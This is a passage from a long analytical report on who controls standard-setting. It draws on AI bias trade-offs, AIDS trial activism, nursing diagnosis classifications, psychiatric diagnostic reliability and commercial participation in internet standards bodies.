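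Bias is the best-known case, and an example with invented figures shows why technical skill can't settle it. Suppose that, in both age groups, the emergency-room system misses a fifth of the urgent patients and wrongly flags a fifth of the others as urgent.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Urgent | 50 | 10 |
| Urgent and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 10 | 18 |
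| Share of flagged patients who are urgent | 80% | 31% |

The developer could call this fair because the error rates are equal. But a flag is correct four times in five for older patients and less than a third of the time for younger ones, so staff may learn to ignore flags on the young. The developer could make those flags more reliable by raising the threshold for younger patients, but the system would then miss more young people in danger. As long as the system makes mistakes and one group has a larger share of urgent cases, nobody can make all these rates equal.

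The engineer can calculate the figures for every possible threshold, but she can't determine from them which kind of equality matters most. Older and younger patients might well disagree about that.

### Patients who learned trial design

AIDS activists in the United States taught themselves enough about clinical trials to change how researchers ran them (Epstein, 1995, *The Construction of Lay Expertise*). This is strong evidence against a common objection to including patients, that they can't follow the technical discussion.

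Mark Harrington had studied German art and film, worked as a coffee-house waiter and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP, an AIDS protest group. He stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Learning the words wasn't enough at first. A virologist remembered an early lecture by Harrington that was so inaccurate he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

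The activists mainly objected to how researchers chose patients. To get "clean" data, researchers often excluded people with unusual test results and people who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton hoped an experimental drug would keep him from going blind, but he was ineligible for the trial because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Activists argued that such rules damaged the data. Some trials couldn't recruit enough patients, and in others, people lied to get in or secretly took other drugs.

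Experts were already debating this criticism when the activists took it up. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale's medical school, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clear answer, from "pragmatic" trials, which allow for the untidiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists took the pragmatic side, and some biostatisticians supported them. The activists also made a moral argument that if experimental drugs were a benefit, women, drug users and ethnic minorities should have a fair chance of getting them. Including these groups would also make a trial's results apply to more people.

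Epstein credits the activists with broader entry criteria, more varied trial populations and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. The activists became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. Their efforts also led to a new definition of AIDS that included HIV-related conditions affecting women, so people outside the profession changed a medical classification. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further, saying that the conflicts over AIDS drugs fundamentally transformed how the US drug regulator operates.

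Critics asked whom these activists represented. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. A prominent gay researcher asked what right they had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. One activist later admitted to having represented activists, who were only some of the people with AIDS.

As hopes of a quick cure faded, several prominent activists became more supportive of the strict trials they had once attacked, because they wanted hard data. Others accused them of conservatism and of being swayed by the prestige of science. A new divide opened in the movement between "lay experts", who could talk to the researchers, and "lay lay" activists, who couldn't. Epstein found little or no evidence that the scientific establishment had co-opted the activists in any fundamental sense. People who learn more about trials may have good reasons to change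 their minds about them, but their former allies may find it hard to tell whether they have sold out.

Epstein shows that the activists changed the trials, but he does not measure whether the new trials found better treatments or found them sooner. The activists also had more power than most users of AI. Researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, and two of the activists' demonstrations outside government agencies drew more than 1,000 people each. Users of AI can seldom threaten to withhold their cooperation, because many are already helping without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues point out that people improve AI systems when they follow a map app through traffic or click around a website.

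### Why public authorities claim the final say

If older and younger patients want different thresholds, neither group has the authority to decide for the other, and the engineer and the nurse don't have it either. Public authorities claim that authority on grounds of legitimacy, because they answer to voters and the other members of the committee don't. Their accountability can be indirect, since voters can't remove a Commission official, but a company's engineer isn't accountable to voters at all.

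Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius applied this concern to the AI Act in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell (2021), they found parts of the proposal sensible but criticised its reliance on "standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience". Most companies will probably follow the harmonised standards, so the private organisations that write them largely decide what the law requires in practice. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard once the Commission has cited it, but the Commission then decides whether to keep it.

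Ebers, in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, also complains of a lack of democratic control, too little involvement of interest groups and limited opportunities for courts to review standards. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the law should not delegate any decision that may affect key political or legal points. This would be hard to put into practice. The threshold at which a triage system shows a red warning can affect such points, so a parliament that took the principle literally would have to vote on it.

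Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias?* that lawmakers keep the law general and leave the detail to standards bodies because legislators can't be expected to have all the answers in a complex, fast-changing field. Standards bodies can respond faster than parliaments, though an international standard can still take three years.

The argument about detail is stronger against parliaments than against regulators. Few legislators could write a test procedure, but a government agency can employ engineers, which is how the US government could write its own standard for booster seats. Writing standards for AI is harder because much of the expertise is inside AI companies and goes out of date quickly. An agency could still hire someone to check a developer's claims.

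Davis and Schmidt also describe a dilemma for the standards bodies. They can decide contested questions such as bias themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek consensus among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. Gornet argues in a 2025 thesis that they often avoid the choice by writing very general standards. These repeat the principles of an ethics charter without saying how to apply them, so each developer has to decide what the principles mean, which is the outcome that the critics of delegation most wanted to avoid.

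It might be better for the authority to choose the values and for the committee to design the test. The health ministry could settle the trade-off between needless hospital trips and missed heart attacks. But it would first have to know what the chatbot can achieve, and would probably have to ask the developer. The ministry isn't neutral either if it hopes the chatbot will let it close some telephone advice lines.

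### Participation for show

Almost everyone in this dispute says users should take part, which makes it tempting to invite them and then ignore them. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" and warn against it. Some cities, for example, require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts who hold the workshops can get their permit without acting on anything the residents said.

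Participation can also improve a product without helping the people who take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, inviting users to help design it in order to raise quality and save time and money. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the method didn't have to benefit the people who helped with the design and was very unlikely to give them any power. The chatbot committee could likewise learn a great deal from the mother at midnight and still give her no say in how safe the chatbot has to be.

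Sloane and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on how people take part. Those who label images, moderate content or supply data are doing work, so companies should ask for their consent, let them opt out and compensate them. Organisers of short consultations should design each one for its setting, make sure it reaches the right people and record how they did this. If a company claims to be pursuing justice, it should form a lasting partnership with the people concerned and share what it knows with them. Sloane and colleagues also propose a searchable database of design failures, including failed attempts at participation, so that others can learn from them.

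They argue from examples and do not test whether any of this gives people more influence. They also wrote their advice for people who design AI systems, and some of it fits a standards committee badly. A standard is useful because it applies in many places, but they hold that participation has to suit a particular place and group. Callers in a large city could tell the committee little about a village with no night bus. Paying participants is easier to arrange. The engineer earns a salary while she sits on the committee, and the mother could at least receive a fee and the cost of a babysitter.

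### Points in dispute

Few people on any side want to exclude the other groups completely. The sides disagree about how much power each group should have, and much of that disagreement depends on four questions.

1. Which groups actually gain control of standards bodies? Some practitioners blame academics, while campaigners blame companies. People can't even agree on who belongs to Europe's AI committee: Corporate Europe Observatory counted a majority from companies and consultancies, but the Commission cites a survey in which other groups make up more than half.

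2. Does involving a group make the standard better? The answer depends partly on what counts as better. A test that costs less, gives steadier scores and misses more heart attacks would please some members of the committee.

3. Does a seat bring influence? CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, contributed to that standard from the beginning. This shows that they took part. To show that they had influence, somebody would have to find a requirement that would have been different without them.

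4. Can the people with the best knowledge be independent? The Commission chose the chair of Siemens' supervisory board as its special envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman is now examining whether it dealt properly with possible conflicts of interest, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair's appointment as AI envoy*, which cites Politico Europe. Company engineers have the same problem, and so does a nurse whose job the chatbot threatens. If nobody who knows enough is independent, a committee can try to balance the interests of its members, or it can let interested experts advise without giving them a vote.

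## What happened to clinicians in nursing classification

People who say that academics take over standards bodies can cite nursing as an example. It is roughly true that working nurses drew up a list of the problems they treat and that theorists rearranged it to suit their theories. Their claim that the working nurses then left is much harder to support, and it is the one that should worry anyone choosing members for an AI committee.

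A nursing diagnosis names a problem that a nurse can treat, while a medical diagnosis usually names a disease. When a man has a stroke, for example, his doctor records the stroke, but his nurse also has to deal with his constipation, his risk of falling and his fear of going home. Marjory Gordon explains in her 1998 history, *Nursing Nomenclature and Classification System Development*, that until the mid-twentieth century nurses had only medicine's disease categories for thinking and writing about such a patient. Gordon knew the subject well but wasn't a neutral historian, because she had been the first president of the main organisation she describes.

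### A hundred people in St. Louis

In 1973 Kristine Gebbie and Mary Ann Lavin, who taught at St. Louis University, called the first national conference on classifying nursing diagnoses. About 100 people took part. Gordon lists staff nurses, clinical specialists, educators, researchers, administrators, theorists and consultants, but doesn't say how many of each. The participants worked from memory, using their experience of practice to propose diagnoses, define them and list their signs. They produced about 100 terms in 29 areas. They did not start from a theory of nursing, because there were several and choosing one would have ruled out the others.

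INKA's *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) reprints the speech Gordon gave at the conference. (INKA, the International Nursing Knowledge Association, is the current name of the organisation that grew out of the conference.) Gordon, a researcher, had studied how nurses recognise complications after surgery, and had searched many textbooks without finding a common definition of haemorrhagic shock. She raised the question of validity before the theorists had written any framework, asking how the conference would decide whether its categories were useful and whether it should survey a cross-section of nurses or recommend clinical trials. She also wanted expert practitioners to keep describing conditions that nobody had named yet.

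INKA now describes the people who saw the need for this work in 1973 as "nurse scholars and educators", which omits the staff nurses on Gordon's list. Anyone who relied on that description might conclude that clinicians had never taken part, and so could not have withdrawn. Two university teachers organised the conference, however, so academics were involved from the start rather than taking over later from clinicians.

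The conference set up a task force, chaired by Gordon, which became the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association (NANDA) in 1982. In the early years, conference attendees approved diagnoses by vote, according to SNAC's *NANDA International* (2016), an entry in a database of archival records. INKA's *From the Archives* (2026) shows some of the material they reviewed in 1980, including a handwritten form that proposed "Powerlessness" as a diagnosis and had spaces for a definition, causes, signs and references.

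Gordon wanted "accepted" to mean only that a diagnosis belonged to nursing and was ready for clinical testing. Some nurses outside the conferences used the diagnoses before they were tested. INKA describes a care plan writer who got an early list of diagnoses in 1982 that had titles but no definitions or instructions. She became an early adopter and later wrote textbooks with two colleagues.

### The theorists' nine patterns

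Until 1986 the classification was an alphabetical list. Gordon thinks this was wise for the time, but it separated related problems such as anxiety and fear. People at the conferences suggested ways to group the diagnoses, including one based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's account of human needs.

Theorists had their own reasons to be interested in classification. In the decades after the Second World War, American nurse educators were trying to build a science of nursing, with doctoral programmes to train its researchers. They had to decide which theories and methods it would use (Tobbell, 2023, *The Transformation of American Nursing*), and a single framework for all nursing diagnoses would have helped them.

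Fourteen prominent theorists worked on a framework between 1977 and 1982. Boston College's *About Marjory Gordon* names Martha Rogers, Margaret Newman, Dorothea Orem and Imogene King among them, along with Sister Callista Roy, who coordinated the work at conferences and by post. Gordon says they worked with clinical specialists who tested the framework, but she doesn't say how many specialists took part or what they did.

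The theorists called their framework of nine concepts "Unitary Man". In 1984 NANDA's taxonomy committee named the concepts "human response patterns", and participants at the 1986 conference accepted them as the structure of the classification. So the theorists wrote the framework but couldn't impose it. Gordon doesn't say how many of the participants who accepted it were clinicians.

The patterns were choosing, communicating, exchanging, feeling, knowing, moving, perceiving, relating and valuing. Suppose a patient has not opened his bowels for four days after a hip operation, and his nurse wants to file constipation under one of these patterns. "Moving" seems to fit, because its definition begins with changing the position of a body but also includes provoking "an excretion or discharge". "Exchanging" means giving, replenishing or losing something while receiving something in return, which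 also fits because the patient takes in food and gets rid of waste.

A nurse might try to classify a patient's constipation by its cause. If he is constipated because he is lying in bed, that favours "moving", and if he isn't drinking enough, that favours "exchanging". If he ignores the urge because he hates using a bedpan behind a curtain, she could even argue for "choosing", which covers selecting between alternatives. All of these may be true of the same man. The definitions don't determine which pattern is right, so a committee has to pick one and the nurse has to remember it. Two hospitals that did their own sorting could report different totals for "exchanging" even if their patients were identical.

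This needn't stop her treating him, because she can write "constipation" in his notes without knowing that the patterns exist. The patterns cause more trouble when somebody uses them as headings on a form. Gordon reports that clinicians tried to use them for assessing patients and in information systems, and that many rejected them as too abstract. For example, a nurse admitting a patient would learn little by asking about his "exchanging", which is one of the patterns.

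Some of the blame belongs to those who used a classification system as an interview guide. INKA warns that its current taxonomy isn't an assessment framework either, and it refers nurses to tools such as Gordon's "functional health patterns". Gordon had therefore devised a rival to the nine patterns. She cites no survey of the clinicians who rejected the nine and gives no numbers. Her account is good evidence that NANDA's leaders knew about the dissatisfaction, but not of how common it was.

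She also reports that methods for validating the taxonomy were available by 1991, but that she found no sign in the literature that anyone had used them on the nine patterns. If she is right, the theorists had no published evidence to offer a clinician who found their patterns useless.

### From a conference vote to a committee

By 1998 NANDA's taxonomy committee was looking for a better arrangement, both because of the clinicians' complaints and because some diagnoses, such as syndromes, crossed several patterns. The committee drafted new domains and classes, and invited people at a conference that April to sort the existing diagnoses into them. INKA's *From Taxonomy I to NANDA® 360* (2026) quotes the report by Kay Avant, who led the committee. Twenty-five people took part, taking 45 minutes to an hour on average. They could look up definitions and ask committee members questions. Their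 comments were generally favourable, but many said the work was harder than they had expected.

Volunteers at a classification conference are not typical nurses. If they found the sorting hard with a committee member beside them, a nurse working without one on a ward would probably find it harder. Still, the committee watched people use its scheme before finishing it, and planned to follow this with a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions.

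The resulting Taxonomy II has 13 domains, including "elimination and exchange", where the nurse can now look for constipation. Open RN's *Appendix A* (2021), part of a free textbook, groups common diagnoses by domain for students. Plainer headings haven't solved every problem. *Nursing Students' Perceptions of Instructional Approaches in Nursing Diagnosis Education* cites several studies in which students kept to a few common diagnoses and overlooked domains such as sexuality and coping. One suspected reason, which a new taxonomy wouldn't fix, is that students aren't yet good at interviewing patients.

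NANDA also changed how it approved diagnoses. By 1998 any nurse could still submit one, but ordinary nurses could no longer approve it by turning up and voting. A committee of seven elected members coordinated the review, consulting nurses who were experts on the subject and any specialist organisations that wanted to take part. Conference participants could discuss the proposal at a forum, and then NANDA's board decided whether to accept it.

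The organisation became NANDA International in 2002 and INKA in May 2026, according to INKA's *Our Story*. NANDA International says the 2024–2026 edition of its classification contains 277 diagnoses, 56 of them new. Committee members and outside experts reviewed each new diagnosis, and each has a stated level of evidence. INKA says its committee also seeks feedback from members and reports its decisions to them. Requiring evidence is easy to defend, but it probably favours researchers over most ward nurses, because searching the literature and writing up cases is part of a researcher's job.

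### Did the clinicians leave?

No count has turned up showing that fewer clinicians attended conferences, joined NANDA or sat on its committees after the theorists' framework arrived, which is the evidence needed to show that they withdrew. No memoir or critic's account describing a walkout has turned up either. Gordon doesn't report one, and she doesn't break down attendance by occupation for any year. The figure of 100 attendees for 1973 can't serve as a baseline because it doesn't show how many were staff nurses.

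Better records may exist in Boston College's library, which holds NANDA's conference files and the minutes and membership lists of a regional group in Massachusetts. *Classification of nursing diagnoses*, the proceedings of the third and fourth conferences, edited by Kim and Moritz, may also help. A historian could compare job titles before and after 1986, though a title such as "clinical specialist" would not show for certain how much of the week a person spent with patients.

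Some evidence suggests that clinicians stayed involved. The Association of Rehabilitation Nurses studied a random national sample of its members and submitted new diagnoses to NANDA as a result. In 1995, nine years after the conference accepted the nine patterns, the association's foundation published a guide that linked 21 rehabilitation diagnoses to treatments and outcomes. Operating-room, psychiatric and holistic nurses also submitted diagnoses through their own organisations.

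Lavin, who helped call the 1973 conference, never stopped practising as a nurse, according to NANDAcast, a podcast about NANDA International. She was the organisation's president from 2002 to 2004, while also setting up a clinic for elderly and disabled people in a St. Louis apartment building. A keynote speaker in NANDA International's (2023) conference programme held posts at a New York hospital and Columbia University. Boston College's *Shaping, Informing, and Communicating Nursing and the Human Experience* lists a poster on putting nursing diagnoses into a Tuscan health service's computers.

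These examples show that clinicians did not withdraw completely, but they don't show what share of the participants were clinicians. An organization could lose most of its staff nurses and still have a president who ran a clinic.

The complaints in Gordon's history also sound as if they came from people who wanted more from the classification. Some nurses said that it neglected the physical problems they dealt with in intensive care, and others that it suited hospitals better than community nursing. Most nurses never belonged to NANDA, so they could ignore its work without withdrawing from anything, just as the family doctors ignored a back-pain standard they had never opened.

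This evidence neither supports nor refutes the withdrawal claim, and the records that could refute it are still in boxes. Documents show that theorists wrote the nine patterns, and Gordon says that many clinicians who tried them rejected them. It is reasonable to infer that clinicians had less influence once a committee and a board replaced the conference vote, but members elected the committee and clinicians could have been on it.

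The evidence is slightly stronger for the broader charge that the organisation drifted towards academics. In 2017 it looked for an academic partner and chose Boston College from five finalists. Its journal began as *Nursing Diagnosis* and is now the *International Journal of Nursing Knowledge*. These changes suggest that it increasingly addresses scholars. But its first home was St. Louis University, so the shift has been small.

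### The Iowa system

Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek led a University of Iowa team that built the Nursing Interventions Classification, a classification of what nurses do, and published the first version in 1992. The team collected the names of treatments from textbooks and other literature, discussed them in focus groups, and had graduate students rate them. It then surveyed individual nurses and specialist organisations, and tried the categories out in hospitals and other settings, where nurses could suggest new ones. The first list had 336 interventions, from "cough enhancement" to giving painkillers through the spine, and by 1998 the list had more than 433.

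The team asked people to judge how similar the interventions were, then used a computer program to group them by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items into small groups and then joins those groups into larger ones. The six largest groups got names such as "safety" and "family". A nurse can guess what belongs under those names, but she could not do so with "exchanging".

Professors ran the Iowa nursing classification, while practitioners answered surveys and tested drafts, so it would be wrong to call it the practitioners' system. It was the theorists who felt excluded. In a 1995 letter to a nursing journal, William Cody complained that the theorists who had given nursing its academic standing "are deliberately being frozen out". Bowker, Star and Spasser describe the dispute in *Classifying Nursing Work* and also quote the team's reply that nursing had reached the point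 of abandoning the theorists' models as its scientific basis. So one group of academics pushed aside another, which a count of professors on the Iowa team would not have shown.

Working nurses at one of the four test sites also complained that learning the classification and the new computer system together was like going to a different foreign country every day. They felt they had gone from experts to novices. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the categories and how much to the computer.

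Despite the surveys, the team's specialities influenced the classification. Some members noticed that it was strong on complex physical care, which several of them knew well, but weaker on community and psychological care. The team also wanted published research behind each category. One member whose proposal lacked such research planned to publish a paper about the intervention, then resubmit the proposal with her paper as a citation.

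The team also left leech therapy out of the first edition, although research supported it, because critics might have ridiculed it. The team included it in the second edition, once they felt secure enough. Surveying practitioners can't prevent decisions like these if other people make the final selection.

The University of Iowa still maintains the classification. In her CV, Dunn Lopez (2025), a professor and registered nurse, gives her position as director of the university's nursing classification centre. This shows the system has survived, but not how many hospitals use it.

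### What a record of nursing should show

For their book *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the Iowa team by reading its minutes, interviewing its members and attending its meetings. They concluded that anyone who classifies work has to trade off comparability, visibility and control.

Comparability means that a category covers the same thing everywhere. If one country counts suppositories as injections and another doesn't, nobody can add up their figures. Visibility means that the record includes work that would otherwise go unnoticed. Nurses badly needed this, because hospitals usually included their work in the price of the room. "I am not a bed!" one nurse protested. For nurses, control means room to use their own judgement.

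The classification's listing of humour as an intervention shows the conflict. It breaks humour down into 15 activities, including finding out what kind of humour a patient likes and choosing suitable material. Listing it gives nurses credit for something that helps patients. But comparing humour in two hospitals requires a shared definition, which has to settle whether sarcasm counts, for example. The tighter the definition, the less freedom nurses have in how they joke. A manager who sees ten minutes of humour on a timesheet may also question whether the ward needs it.

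The team compromised by requiring hospitals to keep the official names and definitions but letting them make modest changes to the activities listed under each. This gave nurses some freedom but made their records less comparable, since two hospitals could record the same intervention and mean somewhat different things by it. A standard for reporting AI tests would involve a similar compromise. Rules strict enough to make two laboratories' reports comparable would leave an evaluator less freedom to follow up on something odd.

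Nurses can have good reasons to avoid a category even when it describes their work accurately. Bowker and colleagues warn that once a hospital can see nursing as a list of separate tasks, it may give the "unskilled" ones to cheaper staff. A nurse who leaves the form blank may be protecting her job or may just be busy, and readers of the records can't tell which.

### Omaha and the operating room

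A visiting-nurse agency in Omaha, Nebraska, developed the Omaha System for staff who see people at home. It covers clients' problems, nurses' actions and outcomes in a single scheme. NANDA and the Iowa projects developed these parts separately, and others had to link them afterwards. Gordon thinks such links are easier to see when one project identifies all three. She also notes that the system's list of problems overlaps considerably with NANDA's, even though NANDA's began at a conference rather than in home nursing.

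The Omaha System is still in use in some form. FNLM's *Honoring the Legacy of Virginia Saba Through Charting a Path Forward*, a programme for a meeting on nursing terminologies, describes an international group of scientists, clinicians and consumers who use simplified Omaha terms to describe people's health from their own point of view. The group's work doesn't show how many agencies use the full version. None of the other systems seems to have been adapted for the people it describes.

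Operating-room nurses submitted diagnoses to NANDA, but their association also developed its own vocabulary, the Perioperative Nursing Data Set, for care before, during and after surgery. Of all these systems, it was the most clearly owned by a practitioners' organisation. Practitioners may not have written it, though, because an association can ask researchers to draft it. This report found no figures on its current use, so it can't yet support the argument that people adopt standards written by their own profession.

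### Why nurses don't use the categories more

Use of nursing classifications varies a great deal. *An Evaluation of the NANDA International, Inc., Diagnostic Classification Among Spanish Nurses* found that NANDA's was the most widely used diagnostic classification in Spain. The survey also found that attitudes differed by professional role, which the analysis traced to academics and managers. Spain's society of emergency nurses recommends nursing diagnoses, according to *Use and Significance of Nursing Diagnosis in Hospital Emergencies*.

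Other evidence is less encouraging. *DIEN Expert System Version 1 to formulate nursing diagnoses* cites research that apparently found an explicit nursing diagnosis in only 0.2% of medical records. *Removing the roadblocks to promoting health equity* argues that electronic records should include nursing classifications more than they do. Pesut (2026), in *Making Nursing Visible*, still calls nurses' contributions "structurally invisible", more than fifty years after the St. Louis conference set out to name them.

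Nurses were reluctant to record their work long before the patterns arrived, so the theorists' abstractions were not mainly to blame. McCloskey complained in 1981, five years before the conference accepted the patterns, that nurses wrote few care plans, although hospitals needed them for accreditation and to take part in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. A source from 1917 describes how, at any convention that discussed record-keeping, "some agitated nurse" would ask whether she should neglect her patients to write about them. Abstract headings may have made nurses more reluctant, but nurses were already short of time to keep records.

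Research funding better explains why the classifications differ in quality. NANDA was a volunteer organisation, and Gordon says that nobody in the United States or Canada offered large grants for identifying and validating diagnoses. The Iowa projects did get large grants, and she credits the grants for the projects' statistics, field tests and clearer procedures. With similar funds, NANDA might have run trials like those psychiatrists ran for their diagnostic manuals. Iowa had more money as well as less theory, so whatever success it had can't be attributed to leaving out the theorists.

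Billing probably matters more to daily use. When a hospital includes nursing in the price of a room, recording what a nurse did earns her department nothing. The Iowa team heard of nurses who did the physiotherapists' work at weekends while any payment went elsewhere. Payment also influenced arguments about the categories. Some nurses wanted diagnoses for healthy behaviour, such as "effective breastfeeding", and others asked whether anyone would pay to treat something that was already going well.

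However, the rules on care plans show that money isn't enough by itself. Hospitals formally needed care plans to stay in Medicare, but nurses wrote few of them. A distant threat to the hospital may do little to change what a tired nurse does at the end of a shift.

Software can make a good classification awkward to use. The Iowa team suspected that some nurses chose whatever appeared on the screen instead of searching for the right term. Software companies and hospitals can also choose among several nursing vocabularies, so data from two hospitals may not match even if both record everything. In NANDA's first taxonomy, the code for a diagnosis depended on its place in the hierarchy, so moving the diagnosis could mean changing the code in every computer that used it. Taxonomy II fixed this by giving each diagnosis a code independent of its position.

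Medicine had its own codes long before nursing did. According to a standard 1990 textbook on medical records, some hospitals removed the nurses' notes from a patient's file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible and eventually destroyed them. Nurses at such a hospital could reasonably doubt that careful wording was worth the effort.

NANDA also had difficulty with problems that nurses and doctors treat together, such as impaired gas exchange in the lungs. It defined a nursing diagnosis as one that leads to outcomes for which the nurse is accountable, so many nurses argued that these shared problems didn't belong. Others saw little use in a classification that left out much of what they did in intensive care. Practitioners were on both sides, so having more of them on the committee wouldn't have ended the argument.

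Billing and medical coding would have held nurses back no matter who wrote the categories. The theorists' patterns were the only obstacle that NANDA could remove by itself, and it did so around 2000. If the patterns' abstractness was a large part of the problem, nurses at hospitals that used the classification both before and after the change should have recorded noticeably more diagnoses afterward. Those hospitals' records could settle this if the nurses' notes were kept.

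## Who gained control in psychiatry, accounting and internet standards

Evidence from nursing alone can't show whether standards bodies in general drift toward academics, but three other fields provide more data. Psychiatrists have tested how often clinicians agree when they use a classification. The engineers who standardise the internet left a decade of public emails. The board that writes American accounting rules has had so few members that two researchers could look up everyone's previous job. The emails show newcomers from companies gaining influence, and the job histories show the same for newcomers from finance.

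### Psychiatry

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which has a chapter on mental disorders. About fifty years ago, a research project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. According to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, later editions of both manuals introduced explicit criteria in response, which a patient meets by having enough of the listed symptoms. In this case, researchers changed how practitioners worked, with good reason.

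For the latest revision, ICD-11, WHO appointed 16 expert working groups. Maercker (2022), in *The ICD-11 Diagnoses in the Mental Health Field*, reports that psychologists and psychiatrists were equally involved at several crucial points. Geoffrey Reed, the WHO official in charge, was a psychologist, and psychologists from Lebanon and Mexico sat on the advisory group. The DSM, by contrast, belongs to an association of psychiatrists. Maercker led one of the ICD-11 groups, so he is praising work he contributed to. His comparison of professions also doesn't show how many members mainly treated patients.

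WHO asked the groups to review the literature and recommend changes that would make the classification more valid, which probably favoured researchers. Clinicians served as testers, and *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* says that 19,000 mental-health and primary-care professionals from 165 countries took part in the field studies. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains that WHO wanted the classification to be useful to clinicians and to work in every country, as well as to be scientifically valid, which gave it practical reasons to ask so many.

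The DSM-5, published in 2013, also had field trials, but they measured reliability for only a few diagnoses. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the trials had two competing aims. They assessed whether clinicians found the diagnoses usable and helpful, which suits practitioners, but they also emphasized biological research that cuts across existing diagnoses, which suits researchers.

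#### Measuring agreement

The DSM-5 trials became known for one low number, a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. Kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two nurses who rated the chatbot's answers agreed on 84 out of 100, but chance alone would have produced about 82, so their kappa was only 0.11. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gives results for 60 people who each had the same computer-assisted interview twice:

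| | Any depressive disorder | Social anxiety disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed both times | 18 | 4 |
| Diagnosed only once | 5 | 12 |
| Diagnosed neither time | 37 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 91.7% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 55% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.29 |

For social anxiety, one interview produced eight diagnoses and the other twelve. If the two interviews' results were unrelated, both would diagnose 8/60 × 12/60 of the people, or about 3%, and neither would diagnose 52/60 × 48/60, or about 69%. Chance agreement is therefore 72%, and kappa is (80 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72), or 0.29. Most of the 80% agreement comes from people who plainly didn't have the disorder. With so few cases, the kappa estimate is also very uncertain, and its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.59.

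#### Why major depression scored so low

The experts' definition of major depression can't by itself explain the poor DSM-5 result, because the DIA-X-5 interview used the same definition and its kappa was 0.77.

The interview format is probably part of the explanation. In a computer-assisted interview everyone is asked the same questions, while two clinicians choosing their own questions may ask about different things. The patients matter too, because a sample with many borderline cases produces more disagreement than one where most people are either very ill or well. The DIA-X-5 figures are also for lifetime diagnoses, so a patient who had recovered between the interviews should still have received the same diagnosis.

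The criteria can produce different diagnoses for the same patient in borderline cases. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. If a woman reports five to one clinician on Monday but forgets to mention her poor sleep to another on Thursday, she loses the diagnosis even though her condition has not improved and neither clinician has made a mistake.

The kappas for DSM-5 and ICD-11, which measure how well clinicians agree, can't be compared directly because the studies used different methods. In the DSM-5 trials, patients were interviewed twice. In the ICD-11 reliability studies, two clinicians attended the same interview. They heard the same answers, so they could disagree only about what the answers meant, and a symptom the patient forgot to mention would be missing from both their notes. One would therefore expect higher kappas for ICD-11 even if the two manuals had identical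 definitions.

A committee that wants a high number can therefore get one by choosing the easier test. That choice may matter more than the committee's mix of professors and clinicians, and few readers of the manual will know about it.

None of this shows that academics took over psychiatric classification. Showing that would require comparing the careers of the people who wrote successive editions. The ICD-11 programme shows that experts can write drafts and have thousands of clinicians test them. But as with the Iowa nursing classification, testing a draft gives clinicians less power than writing it.

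### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on, such as those for routing data and assigning network addresses. It started in 1986, and most of its early members were academic and government researchers. Companies had less reason to take part because the US National Science Foundation prohibited commercial use of the internet before 1991. Even so, about a third of the people at its meetings in 1990 worked for vendors.

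The economist Timothy Simcoe measured how participation in the IETF changed once there was money in internet standards. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2012, he used the email lists on which the IETF's working groups do much of their business. He calculated the share of email domains on each list that were commercial, meaning that they ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

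This is the clearest shift in the three fields, and it was away from academics, the opposite of what their critics describe. But an email address shows only a person's employer, so a research scientist at IBM would count as a "suit".

#### How he linked companies to delay

Anyone can submit a draft to a working group. The group's chair decides whether the draft has "rough consensus", which requires agreement from well over half of the active participants, and a steering group then reviews it. The average standard took 774 days, or just over two years.

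Simcoe expected commercial groups to be slower because their standards create winners and losers. For example, Microsoft and AOL sent proposals to a group working on instant messaging while they were competing for that market. If the group chose AOL's design, Microsoft might have to rebuild its product, so Microsoft had a reason to hold out even if AOL's design was good.

But commercial groups might also be slow because their technology is complicated. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's other documents, which offer information or describe experiments. These go through the same process, often in the same groups, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity caused the delays, both kinds of document should have been slower in commercial groups.

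With each extra percentage point of commercial participation in the internet standards groups, the delay for standards relative to other documents grew by 7.8 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which comes to nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

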